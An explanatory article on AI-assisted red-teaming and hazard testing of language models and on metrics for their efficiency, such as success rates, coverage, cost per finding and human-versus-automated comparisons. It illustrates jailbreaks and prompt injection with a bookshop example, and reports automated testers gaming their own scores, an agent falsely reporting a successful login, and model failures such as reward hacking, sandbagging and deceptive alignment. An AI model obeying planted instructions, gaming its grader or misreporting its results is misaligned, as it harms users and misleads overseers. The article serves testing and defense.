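# Efficiency of AI-assisted red-teaming and hazard testing, and how it is measured

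## What AI-assisted red-teaming and hazard testing are

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find failures before others do. It began in the 1960s, when the US military ran Cold War simulations to anticipate Soviet threats, as *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) recounts. Computer security specialists later adopted the practice, and AI developers now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In hazard testing, which is more systematic, a tester checks a system against a list of ways it could cause harm. Both take a lot of skilled human time, and AI systems now do much of the work, from inventing attacks to grading the results.

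Red-teaming differs from ordinary use in its intent. A customer might get a rude reply from a system by accident. *STAR* (2024) describes a red-teamer as someone who sets out to produce bad behavior and reports how to reproduce it. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) also counts AI testers, defining red-teaming as the structured use of "people or AI" to explore a new system's risks.

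Suppose a bookshop runs an AI assistant on its website, tells it never to reveal the staff discount code, and hires a tester. If the tester types a message that gets the assistant to reveal the code, that message is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help it should refuse. The tester can also leave an instruction inside a book review. When a customer asks for a summary of the reviews, the assistant reads the instruction and puts an unwanted book in the customer's basket. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that it acts against its user. A judge, who may be a person or another AI model, then decides whether each attempt worked. This can be hard to decide if, for example, the assistant reveals half the code or makes up a code that the till rejects.

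The attack success rate is the share of attempts that work, or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt works. Suppose the shop has ten rules and the tester sends twenty messages against each. If six of the 200 messages succeed and break three rules between them, the rate is 3 percent by attempts and 30 percent by scenarios. The rate by scenarios also depends on the number of attempts. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review for policymakers chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts. A chance of about 7 percent per attempt would produce that result if the attempts were independent. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) adds that the rate may differ from one session to the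 next. The rate also depends on which attacks the tester chose, so comparing different applications can be misleading.

The rate also doesn't measure how harmful a successful attack is. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, points out that some jailbreaks unlock minor misbehavior and others a wide range of harmful help, and that there is no agreed scale of severity. Its own draft scale for jailbreaks related to cyberattacks runs from 0 to 4. The score is based on how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it.

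### Two senses of "hazard"

People who test AI models usually use "hazard" to mean a category of harmful output. A widely used list of hazards comes from AILuminate, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems) run by MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of companies and researchers. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and distinguishes it from risk, which combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. The paper sorts twelve hazards into three groups.

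| Group | What it covers | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Replies that could lead to bodily harm | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
| Nonphysical | Replies that could lead to crime or to other individual or social harm | Intellectual property; defamation; nonviolent crimes; hate; privacy |
| Contextual | Replies that are harmful in some settings and harmless in others | Specialized advice (election, financial, health, legal); sexual content |

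The official test set has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each hazard category. MLCommons keeps it confidential so that developers cannot tune their models to it. A second set of the same size is for practice. The system being tested replies once to each prompt, and a group of language models judges whether the reply breaks the written policy for that hazard. People check a small sample of these judgments. MLCommons then grades the system against a reference system. "Good" means between half and one and a half times as many violating replies as the reference, and "Excellent" means fewer than 0.1 percent violating replies.

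This kind of grade measures compliance with a policy, which is narrower than safety. For example, medical advice passes if it carries a disclaimer, even if the advice is wrong. The prompts imitate only two kinds of user, one who asks directly and one who knows a little about safety measures and gives a misleading excuse. Ghosh and colleagues say that neither represents an expert who adapts to each reply.

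Red-teaming differs from hazard testing in that it tests a model under attack. MLCommons runs a separate jailbreak benchmark, which applies attack techniques and reports the "Resilience Gap", the difference between a model's safety score in normal conditions and its score under attack. None of the 39 models MLCommons tested scored as well under attack as in normal conditions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes the same pattern in several frontier models rated "Good" or "Very Good". A good hazard grade is therefore weak evidence about what a determined attacker will get from a model.

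Engineers use the word "hazard" in an older sense. In hazard analysis, they work out on paper how a chemical plant, vehicle or machine could cause harm, before or alongside physical tests. Their methods include HAZOP (a review of what follows if flow, pressure or temperature departs from the design) and STPA (a search for unsafe control actions). They produce a list of hazards with their causes and safeguards. An AI model that drafts part of this list saves a different kind of labor from one that sends prompts to a chatbot. Engineers can't rupture a reactor thousands of times to see what happens, as testers can with chatbot prompts, so the quality of the analysis depends on whether the list is complete, which is hard to score.

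### The steps of a test campaign

A campaign begins with decisions about scope: which version to test, which kinds of attacker to imitate and which behavior counts as a failure. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behavior for GPT-4, but focused more on misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. Testing a model without its safeguards shows what it is capable of, but the findings may be obsolete by the time the finished product ships. AI can help by proposing goals for the attacks, but it is still up to the system's owner to choose among them and decide which behavior is acceptable.

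The next step is writing the attacks. People draw on experience or knowledge of a field, and a language model can generate thousands of variations on an instruction. According to OpenAI, automated red-teaming easily produces examples at scale but tends to repeat known strategies or come up with new ones that do not work. Running the attacks is the easiest step to automate, since software can send prompts continuously. An automated red-teamer also uses each reply to shape the next attempt, as OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) does.

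AI can now do much of the work in a red-teaming campaign, including judging replies. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, reports a test of three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Software generated hundreds of thousands of attempts, and a panel of five AI models reviewed every apparent success, which counted only if at least four of them agreed. This second review removes false alarms, but it can't catch successes that the first judge missed, because the panel reviews only apparent successes.

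After judging, the tester repeats each successful attack, because a model can answer the same prompt differently another time. The tester also removes duplicates, because a hundred successful attacks may all exploit the same weakness in different words. Software can repeat attacks and group similar ones with little effort, but someone who knows the system often has to decide whether two differently worded attacks exploit the same flaw. A confirmed finding is a failure that someone has checked, reproduced and counted once.

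A red-teaming report gives the prompt, the reply, the category, and the level of risk with reasons. A model can draft the report, but judging how serious an answer about chemistry or law is may take a specialist. The developer then changes the model or adds a filter and runs the old attacks again. Ahmad and colleagues see the lasting value of human work in this last step. For instance, after testers found gaps in DALL-E 3, OpenAI used GPT-4 to expand their prompts into a larger, repeatable test. Retesting with saved attacks is quick and cheap, but it only checks for known weaknesses.

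The sequence of steps in red-teaming is fairly standard by now. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, divides the work into eight phases, from planning to remediation. It stresses reproducible findings and measurable outcomes.

"AI-assisted" testing can mean two different arrangements. In one, a person asks a chatbot for fifty phrasings of an attack, sends them, reads the answers and decides what to try next, and so works for as long as the test runs. In the other, a system writes, sends, reads and retries without a person at each step. In this arrangement, people spend most of their hours setting up the test and checking its findings, so counting only the hours in between overstates the time saved.

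### From crowdworkers to mixed teams

Two projects published in 2022 mark the starting points of manual and automated testing of language models. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a large manual campaign in which Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with its models and try to make them behave badly. At each turn, workers saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave them two chances per turn to catch a failure. They produced 38,961 attacks. Workers completed at least ten conversations an hour, so the attacks took at most about 3,900 hours, not counting review.

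In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, about 50 people produced some 80 percent of the attacks. Some workers, whose pay depended on volume, reused a template that asked for an insulting term for one group after another. When three reviewers re-rated a sample of 1,000 attacks, they and the original attackers often disagreed about which had succeeded. Agreement was 0.32 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and 0.49 when the five-point rating was reduced to yes or no. Duplicate attacks and unreliable judging were therefore problems before red-teaming was automated. Ganguli and colleagues called the manual approach expensive and possibly slow, and planned to compare it with automated methods.

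At the AI company DeepMind, Perez, Huang and colleagues had already automated red-teaming by using one model to test another, as described in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). The first model writes a question, the target model answers it, and a classifier (a program trained to sort text) flags offensive answers. The first model wrote half a million questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7 percent) drew offensive answers.

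Perez and colleagues then trained the attacking model with a reward for each offensive answer it elicited. Its success rate rose roughly tenfold, to above 40 percent, but 78 percent of its questions now contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" Much of the gain came from repeating this one innocent question, which the success rate alone does not show. They presented the method as a complement to manual testing and warned that a flawed classifier could raise false alarms or miss whole kinds of failure.

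Practice since then has combined the two. OpenAI relied mainly on people when outside experts tested its image generator DALL-E 2 in early 2022. By late 2024 it was using three approaches, described by Ahmad and colleagues. In manual red-teaming, people write the prompts and assess the outputs. In automated red-teaming, models or templates generate the prompts, and classifiers sometimes grade the results. In mixed red-teaming, people typically write a first set of prompts and a model expands it. The testers may be company staff or outsiders, who bring specialist knowledge and some independence. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that campaigns with outside experts take a lot of time and money, and hope automation will free people to work where they are most useful.

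### Why speed matters

Developers may have only days or hours to test a nearly finished model before its release, and every repair they make in that time changes the model, so they have to test it again. OpenAI says it built an automated red-teamer partly because human exercises take so long to design and run that they limit how quickly the company can find new kinds of failure.

Attackers can start work as soon as a model is released, and they have no time limit. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026 after extensive red-teaming, and shortly afterward a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, so the dispute was partly about what counts as one.

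Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes Anthropic's account of a test in which 183 people tried to get a guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions for a reward of up to $15,000. They spent more than 3,000 hours over two months, or about 16 hours each, and nobody obtained all ten answers. The Decoder reported that hackers then broke through the system within days. Two months of testing was not enough, though it is already longer than many release schedules allow. If an automated tester could make the same number of attempts in an afternoon, and someone could confirm its findings just as quickly, there would be time for a repair and a second test before release.

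## How time savings, cost and coverage are defined

An automated red-teamer can reduce elapsed time, human labor or the number of requests to the system under test, and it can reduce one while increasing another. A tester who starts a run at six in the evening and reads the results at nine the next morning has waited fifteen hours but worked for perhaps one. If five reviewers then work in parallel for eight hours each to check the results, they add eight hours of elapsed time and forty hours of labor.

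| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | Time of the result minus time of the start | How many people worked, and any set-up before the start |
| Person-hours | Hours worked, added up over everyone involved, including set-up, checking and reporting | Waiting time and computing costs |
| Requests to first success | Requests sent up to and including the first that works, averaged over scenarios | Human labor, and often the scenarios that no attack broke |
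| Success rate at a fixed query budget | Scenarios broken within K requests ÷ scenarios tried | Whether success took one request or all K |
| Confirmed findings per hour | Confirmed findings ÷ hours | How serious the findings are, and whether the hours are clock hours or person-hours |
| Cost per confirmed finding | (Labor + computing + set-up) ÷ confirmed findings | The cost of the next finding, which tends to rise as the easy ones run out |

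The speed-up from a tool is the old time divided by the new time. This comparison is valid only if both methods produce the same output and someone measured the old time. If a tool produces three findings in an hour and a team produces thirty in a week, their times can't be compared directly. If a company recalls that the work "used to take about three weeks", the calculated speed-up depends as much on that recollection as on the tool.

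### Requests and success rates

Counting requests gives a result that doesn't depend on how fast the computers are, but the average depends on how failed attacks are counted. Suppose a tester tries ten scenarios with a limit of 100 requests each, breaks seven of them after three requests on average, and fails on the rest. The average is 3 requests if the tester leaves out the failures, and about 32 if each failure counts as 100. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) counts each failure at the full budget, which is five attempts in its main experiments. This still understates the effort if breaking a scenario would have taken more than the full budget.

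*Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which measures how readily AI agents assist with harmful tasks, uses a method from medical statistics to account for harmful goals that no attack has reached. When a clinical trial ends while some patients are still alive, statisticians record those patients as survivors up to that point, without guessing a date of death. The paper similarly records a goal as unreached up to the last attack strategy tried, without guessing when an attack would have succeeded. For each number of strategies s, it then calculates the share of goals reached within the first s strategies. Plotted against s, these shares form a discovery curve, which shows the success rate at any budget up to the limit.

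A single success rate contains much less information than the discovery curve. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) notes that the standard rate gives the same credit to an attack that works on the first request and one that uses up the whole budget. The paper proposes a score that gives full credit for a success in one step and none for a failure. It discounts slower successes by an amount that grows with the square of the number of extra steps. This rewards efficiency, but unlike the discovery curve, the score may not distinguish an attacker that rarely succeeds but does so immediately from one that often succeeds after many steps.

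More attempts raise the chance of at least one success. If each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At 1 percent per attempt, 392 attempts give a 98 percent chance. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses this example in examining a study that reported a success rate of 89 percent for its own jailbreak method and 31 percent for a rival. The study had sampled 392 replies per harmful request for its own method and one for the rival.

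Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition without a jailbreak. They sent 160 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, and sampled 50 replies to each at a setting that makes replies more random. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts each, the best method scored 88 percent on this model, although with a different judge. A developer who says that an automated red-teamer finds more than simpler methods should therefore show that it beats resending the same request under the same budget.

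A reader can't work out the success rate over many attempts from the average rate per attempt. Suppose two systems both fail on 20 percent of single attempts. The first fails 20 percent of the time on every request, while the second fails 40 percent of the time on half the requests and never on the rest. After ten attempts per request, an attacker has broken 89 percent of the requests on the first system and 50 percent on the second. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect in their experiments. Making the settings more random hardly changed the success rate per attempt but raised the rate over 49 attempts.

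The strength of the evidence from a test that finds no harmful replies also depends on how many prompts it used. If a system misbehaves on 1 percent of prompts, 299 independent prompts have just under a 5 percent chance of all drawing harmless replies, so a clean result is good evidence that the true rate is below 1 percent. If the system misbehaves on one prompt in 100,000, the same result is almost certain, so it provides almost no evidence against a rate that low. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives how many clean replies it takes to distinguish a harm rate p from half that rate. Shifting the odds tenfold toward the lower rate takes roughly 4.6 ÷ p clean replies, which is about 460 at a rate of 1 percent and 460,000 at one in 100,000.

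Improving attacks can provide more evidence about a model's safety than running more of them. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign would succeed 90 percent of the time against an unsafe model and 10 percent of the time against a safe one. A single failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is the safe one by nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean replies to provide the same evidence if the unsafe model misbehaved on one prompt in a thousand and the safe one half as often. But if the campaign would also succeed 85 percent of the time against the safe model, even five failures in a row would provide less evidence than the single failure did in the first case. Attacks per hour is an even worse measure of a testing method than attack success rate, which Kaur concludes is the wrong one because it covers only what happens with unsafe models.

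### Six metrics in one comparison

Some evaluations report several measures side by side. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Red-Teaming Framework for Large Language Model Security Assessment*, compared an automated red-teamer with three AI safety experts, each with more than five years' experience, who worked in eight-hour sessions. The experts followed a protocol that ran from analyzing threats and brainstorming by category to free exploration and checking one another's results. Both sides looked for failures in six categories:

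- reward hacking, in which a model appears to complete a task without doing it
- deceptive alignment, in which it hides its aims
- data exfiltration, in which it discloses private information
- sandbagging, in which it underperforms on purpose
- inappropriate use of tools
- chain-of-thought manipulation, in which the reasoning it displays is misleading

| Metric | Definition | Experts | Automated |
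|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery rate | Distinct vulnerabilities per hour of testing | 1.5 | 5.9 |
| Coverage | Share of categories with at least one high-confidence detection | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Severity | Share of findings at each level (here, high severity) | 8 of 12 (67%) | 21 of 47 (45%) |
| False positives | Share of flagged replies that were not vulnerabilities | 8% | 11% |
| Reproducibility | Share of reported vulnerabilities that testers could trigger consistently | 92% | 89% |
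| Novelty | Share of findings absent from earlier literature | 3 of 12 (25%) | 12 of 47 (26%) |

The automated red-teamer found 3.9 times as many vulnerabilities as the experts did. A smaller share of its findings were severe, but it still found more than twice as many severe vulnerabilities as they did. Its findings were new about as often as the experts' were. It also found more vulnerabilities than AdvPrompter, an earlier automated method, which found 23.

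Both discovery rates are the number of findings divided by eight hours, so they are rates per clock hour. The three experts put in 24 person-hours, so their rate was half a finding per person-hour. A comparable rate for the automated system would have to include the time people spent setting it up and the time two experts spent confirming each of its 47 findings. The number of attempts also differed greatly between the two sides. Wei and colleagues report that their system runs 120 full evaluations a minute, which would allow 57,600 in eight hours.

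The reported cost is $12.50 per vulnerability, including language model fees, and the reported saving is 3.9 expert hours per vulnerability. That saving is hard to reconcile with the rest of the data, because the experts spent only two person-hours per finding (24 hours for 12 findings), and a tool can't save more time than the task takes. The ratio between the two discovery rates is also 3.9, so the figure may be that ratio mislabeled as hours.

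The coverage scores also depend on exactly how coverage is defined. The experts found at least one vulnerability in five of the six categories but scored four, presumably because none of their detections in one category counted as high-confidence. A more basic problem is that the paper calls its main target, GPT-OSS-20B, a "hypothetical" model, although OpenAI released a real model of that name in August 2025. It is therefore unclear what the two sides were testing, which makes the comparison more useful as a set of definitions than as evidence of a fourfold gain.

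Wei and colleagues measure false positives by dividing false alarms by all the replies their system flagged. In statistics, the false positive rate usually means false alarms divided by all harmless replies, and the two figures can be far apart. For example, a judge might read 10,000 harmless replies and 100 harmful ones, and flag 100 of the harmless replies and all of the harmful ones. The usual false positive rate would be 1 percent, while Wei and colleagues' measure would give 50 percent.

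Srivastava and colleagues recommend sorting a judge's decisions into correct flags, false alarms, correct passes and misses. Testers can use these counts to calculate precision (correct flags divided by all flags) and recall (correct flags divided by all real failures). None of the six metrics measures recall, which requires someone to look for failures among the replies the judge passed.

### One faster stage in a whole campaign

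A large gain at one stage of a campaign may not show up in the total, as in this invented example. A team spends 400 person-hours testing a chatbot and confirms ten findings. For its next campaign, it uses an automated red-teamer that cuts the labor of attacking by a factor of 50. The tool produces many more apparent successes, all of which need judging, and the team confirms 50 findings.

| Invented campaign | Before | After |
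|---|---|---|
| Planning (person-hours) | 60 | 60 |
| Attacking | 200 | 4 |
| Judging | 80 | 400 |
| Reporting | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 400 | 524 |
| Confirmed findings | 10 | 50 |
| Person-hours per finding | 40 | 10.5 |

The tool's maker could advertise a 50-fold speed-up while the team's manager complained that the campaign took 31 percent more labor than the last one, and both would be right. Each finding took about a quarter as much labor as before.

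The computer designer Gene Amdahl described the limit on such gains in 1967. If a stage takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s) times faster. Attacking took half of the original 400 hours and became 50 times faster, so p is 0.5, s is 50, and the campaign should become 1.96 times faster. Even if attacking took no time, the other 200 hours would remain, so the campaign would be only twice as fast.

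Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work stays the same. In the invented campaign, judging grew fivefold, so the total hours rose instead of nearly halving as the law predicts. Judging took eight hours per finding before and after. If the team had stopped at ten findings, it would have needed about 80 hours for judging and 204 in all, which matches the law's prediction.

Another computer scientist, John Gustafson, objected in 1988 that people with faster machines usually take on larger problems, so it is fairer to ask how long the larger job would have taken the old way. At 40 hours per finding, 50 findings would have taken 2,000 person-hours by hand, which makes the new method 3.8 times faster. This assumes the team could have kept finding failures by hand at the same rate, which is doubtful because later failures are usually harder to find.

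The example favors the tool by assuming that 50 findings take no longer to report than ten. If each finding still took six hours to report, the total would be 764 hours, or about 15 per finding. A real campaign would also have to count the cost of buying or building the tool, which adds a lot to the first campaign and less to each later one.

### Coverage and clustering

Coverage is the share of items on a list that a test has reached. "Reached" can mean that the tester tried an attack in a category or that an attack worked there, as in the comparison by Wei and colleagues. If only successes count, a test of a system with no weakness in some category can never reach full coverage, however thorough it is. Counting attempts better measures the tester's diligence, but a single weak attempt is enough for a category to count as covered.

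The coverage score also depends on how finely the tester divides the list. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) presents an automated red-teamer for AI agents that reached all nine of its risk categories and all twelve of its attack strategies within its first 500 successful attacks. Of the 108 possible pairings of a category with a strategy, it had by then reached just over 95 with attacks that start from the agent's internal state and about 65 with attacks that come from its surroundings. It reached more pairings as the run continued. After 500 successes, its coverage was therefore complete when measured by category or by strategy, but nearly 90 percent for internal attacks and about 60 percent for external ones when measured by pairing.

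The number of "distinct" failures also depends on how they are counted. In tests reported in *RedTopic* (2025), open models had 10 percent more vulnerabilities than commercial ones when counted by wording, 15 percent more by sentence and 35 percent more by topic. A vendor who can choose the level of counting after the test can make the same difference look small or large.

Two tests with full coverage can still differ greatly in how evenly their findings are spread across types. *ASPIRE* (2026) measures this spread with two indices, which it applies separately to the consequences of an attack, the method and the place where the attacker hid the instruction. Shannon entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is each type's share of the findings, is highest when the findings are evenly spread. The Gini-Simpson index, 1 − Σ p², is the probability that two findings drawn at random are of different types. Suppose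 two testers each report 50 findings that cover all five types. The Gini-Simpson index is 0.80 for a tester with ten findings of each type and 0.15 for one with 46 of one type and one of each of the others.

*AutoPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection, uses a measure that also works when an attack combines several techniques. It averages the difference between the sets of techniques used in pairs of successful attacks. The result is 0 if all attacks use the same techniques and 1 if no two share any. The paper also takes two precautions that any comparison of coverage could adopt. It compares attackers at an equal number of successes, because coverage grows with the number of successes. It also adds a measure of diversity that uses no list of techniques, because the tool builds its attacks from the same list that the coverage score is based on and could score well for that reason alone.

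An attacker's attempts can cluster more as it improves, as happened in 2022 when DeepMind's trained attacker kept returning to its question about being invisible. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) measured this in three runs in which attacker and defender adapted to each other. By the final check, the attacker's success had risen sharply in all three runs, while its diversity ratio, where 1 means no reduction, had fallen to about 0.62. The ratio had been between 0.79 and 1.08 at the fourth round, so a test that stopped there would have missed most of the loss.

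### Estimating what testers have not found

If a team plots the number of distinct findings against the hours or requests used, the curve usually rises steeply and then flattens. A flat curve is a reasonable signal to stop using that method, but it can mean either that little is left to find or that the tester has run out of ideas. An automated red-teamer that repeats one technique will soon produce a flat curve even if the system has many other vulnerabilities.

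The Good-Turing estimate, which dates from 1953, measures how much a sample has missed by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the size of the sample. If 12 of a tester's 200 successful attacks are the only ones of their type, the chance that the next success will be of a new type is about 12 ÷ 200, or 6 percent. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses this idea to estimate how much of a machine learning system's use falls in conditions for which there is too little data. The analyst first has to decide what counts as a separate condition. In red-teaming, the estimate also holds only for more attacks made in the same way, and someone who attacks differently may find new types at a much higher rate.

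Comparing two separate searches gives an estimate of the total number of failures. Biologists estimate animal populations this way. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see how many of a second catch carry marks. For testers, the estimated total is N = n1 × n2 ÷ m, where n1 and n2 are the numbers of failures that each tester found and m is the number that both found. The formula works because, if the searches are independent, the second tester should find the same share of the first tester's failures as of all failures.

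Suppose a person finds 20 failures in the bookshop's assistant, an automated red-teamer finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 30 ÷ 12, or 50 failures. The two lists together contain 38, so about 12 have not been found. If only three had appeared on both lists, the estimate would have been 200, which would mean each tester had found only a small share of the failures.

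The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every failure is equally easy to find, and neither assumption is likely to hold. If a system has 40 easy failures, each of which a tester has a 50% chance of finding, and 60 hard ones, each with a 5% chance, two testers working separately would each find about 23 failures and have about ten in common, mostly easy ones. The formula would then estimate a total of about 52 instead of 100. Two automated red-teamers built on the same language model would probably also miss many of the same failures, which would lower the estimate further. But if one tester deliberately avoids areas the other has covered, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

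Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the 1990s to decide whether a document or a piece of code needs another inspection, with mixed results. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, found that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults because software work does not fully meet its assumptions. They proposed a correction based on experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* (1997) tested several versions of the method against data from actual inspections and concluded that none was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

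El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, were more hopeful. They simulated two-person inspections under 48 combinations of conditions, varying inspector skill and defect difficulty. The best version was the statistician Douglas Chapman's, (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1, which corrects a bias in small samples and still gives an answer when the two lists have nothing in common. Using it to decide whether to inspect again led to better decisions than never inspecting again. That is a low bar, because inspections find only 57 percent of defects on average, according to a review El-Emam and Laitenberger cite. For red-teaming with two testers, it seems safest to treat the estimate as a rough minimum, and to trust it more when it implies that many failures remain than when it implies that few do.

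Neither the overlap between two searches nor the coverage of a list measures hazards that the searches could not find or the list leaves out. If both testers send only text, neither can find a failure that only an image triggers, so the estimated total excludes it however large the overlap is. The automated red-teamer of Wei and colleagues reached all six categories, but none concerns self-harm or discrimination, so the target could have failed on every such prompt without affecting the score. Likewise, the twelve hazards in AILuminate do not include an assistant putting an unwanted book in a customer's basket. Adding a category for this would reduce the coverage of a test that covered the whole old list from 100 to 92 percent, with no change to the test or the system.

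## Controlled comparisons of human and automated testers

When people and software attack the same targets, a difference in their results can't be due to one side having easier targets. The organizers still have to decide how many people count as one tester, how long each side may work, and whether to count attempts, hours or dollars, and these decisions can change which side does better.

### A prize competition and an automated search

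Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They tested eight of these defenses on AI agents, using both human attackers and an automated search. The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. Each participant wrote an injection, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and learned whether the attack had worked. In the automated search, one language model rewrote earlier injections and another scored the results from 1 to 10. The search could send up to 800 queries per scenario.

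The competition and the search had 29 scenarios in common.

| Tester | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All competitors, counted as one tester | 100% |
| Best of the three individuals who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, one run | 69% |
| The other two individuals who tried all 29 | Less than the search |

Of 29 scenarios, 69 percent is 20 and 75 percent is closest to 22, so the best individual beat the search by about two scenarios. This lead is small, especially since that person was picked as the best of three after the results were known. The search ranked second when compared with the three individuals.

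The pooled result of 100 percent measures whether anyone in a large crowd can break a scenario. Adding people raises the chance of at least one success, just as repeating an attack does. If 300 people each have an independent 1 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95 percent. This measure is a sensible way to judge a defense, because one successful attacker can be enough to cause harm, but it is little help in deciding whether a company should hire a tester or run a program. A competition attracts a crowd cheaply, at about $40 per entrant in this case, but only because most entrants win nothing.

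Pooling also affects the comparison by number of queries. Nasr and colleagues found that people needed fewer queries than the search, but they counted a scenario as broken at a given budget if any one competitor had broken it within that budget. If 300 people send 50 queries each, they send 15,000 in total, while the search had 800.

The search ran only once on each scenario. Nasr and colleagues note that its results vary a lot from run to run and that several independent runs would probably improve them. More runs would not help, though, if the search failed on the same nine scenarios every time.

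Competitors also put in uneven effort. They chose which scenarios to attack and for how long, and they earned more for shorter injections, so many had a reason to keep submitting after they had succeeded. This led to odd success rates per submission. In one challenge, 29 percent of submissions worked against an undefended model and 44 percent against the same model with a defense. The defense is unlikely to have helped the attackers, and the two sets of submissions more likely came from people with different skill or practice. Nasr and colleagues say the comparison with individuals would be more reliable if everyone had made the same number of attempts at each scenario.

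They also warn against comparing the number of attempts before the first success, because an attempt takes a person far longer than it takes a program. Software may send many times more queries and still finish sooner, so a comparison favors people if it limits queries and software if it limits clock time. Averaging competitors' results has the opposite problem to pooling them. It makes people as a group look weaker than a skilled tester, because an open competition attracts many beginners.

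Nasr and colleagues checked successful attacks by hand, a useful precaution because another of their automated attackers learned to raise its score without defeating the defense. In October 2025, they concluded that developers could not yet rely entirely on automated testing. The balance between human and automated testers may have shifted since then, as OpenAI reports 84 percent for GPT-Red and 13 percent for people.

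### Professionals and agents on a university network

Penetration testing is the branch of red-teaming in which specialists attack an organization's computers and networks with its permission. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten professionals with several AI agents on a large university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and was asked to work for at least ten hours.

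Lin and colleagues' own agent, ARTEMIS, uses one language model to supervise others, which work on separate leads at the same time. Another component tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. The team ran one version with GPT-5 and another with a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted toward the comparison.

Testers earned between 1 point (informational) and 8 points (critical) for the severity of each valid finding, plus points for how hard it was to detect and exploit. Testers who confirmed a weakness but didn't exploit it received a small deduction instead of the exploitation points.

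| Tester (overall rank) | Submitted | Valid | Severity points | Difficulty points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top professional (1) | 13 | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models (2) | 11 | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Professional (3) | 8 | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Professional (4) | 13 | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 (7) | 11 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Lowest professional (13) | 3 | 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |

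The mixed version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Its high rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, because it would have come second on severity alone and third on either difficulty or the number of valid findings. The professionals' ranking depends more on the formula. The one in fourth place had the most severity points of anyone, but had confirmed many weaknesses without exploiting them. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS beat five professionals, one of them by only 0.2 points.

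The ranking formula doesn't deduct points for false alarms, which favors the agents. The professionals submitted 71 findings, and 69 were valid (97 percent). The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22, and 15 were valid (68 percent). A client who has to check every report would notice this difference. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had sent it back to the login page.

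Together, the professionals found 49 distinct vulnerabilities, most of which only one or two of them noticed. As in the prize competition, comparing one run of an agent with this total would be misleading. The average professional made 6.9 valid findings, compared with 9 and 6 for the two versions of ARTEMIS. Individual professionals made between 3 and 13, so a client who hires only one can't count on an average result either.

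The GPT-5 version cost $18.21 an hour in model fees, and the mixed version cost $59. Lin and colleagues compare this with the average salary of a US penetration tester, about $60 an hour. At these rates, ten hours of work comes to about $30 per valid finding for the GPT-5 version, $66 for the mixed version and $87 for the average professional. The professionals were actually paid $2,000 each, which comes to $290 per valid finding.

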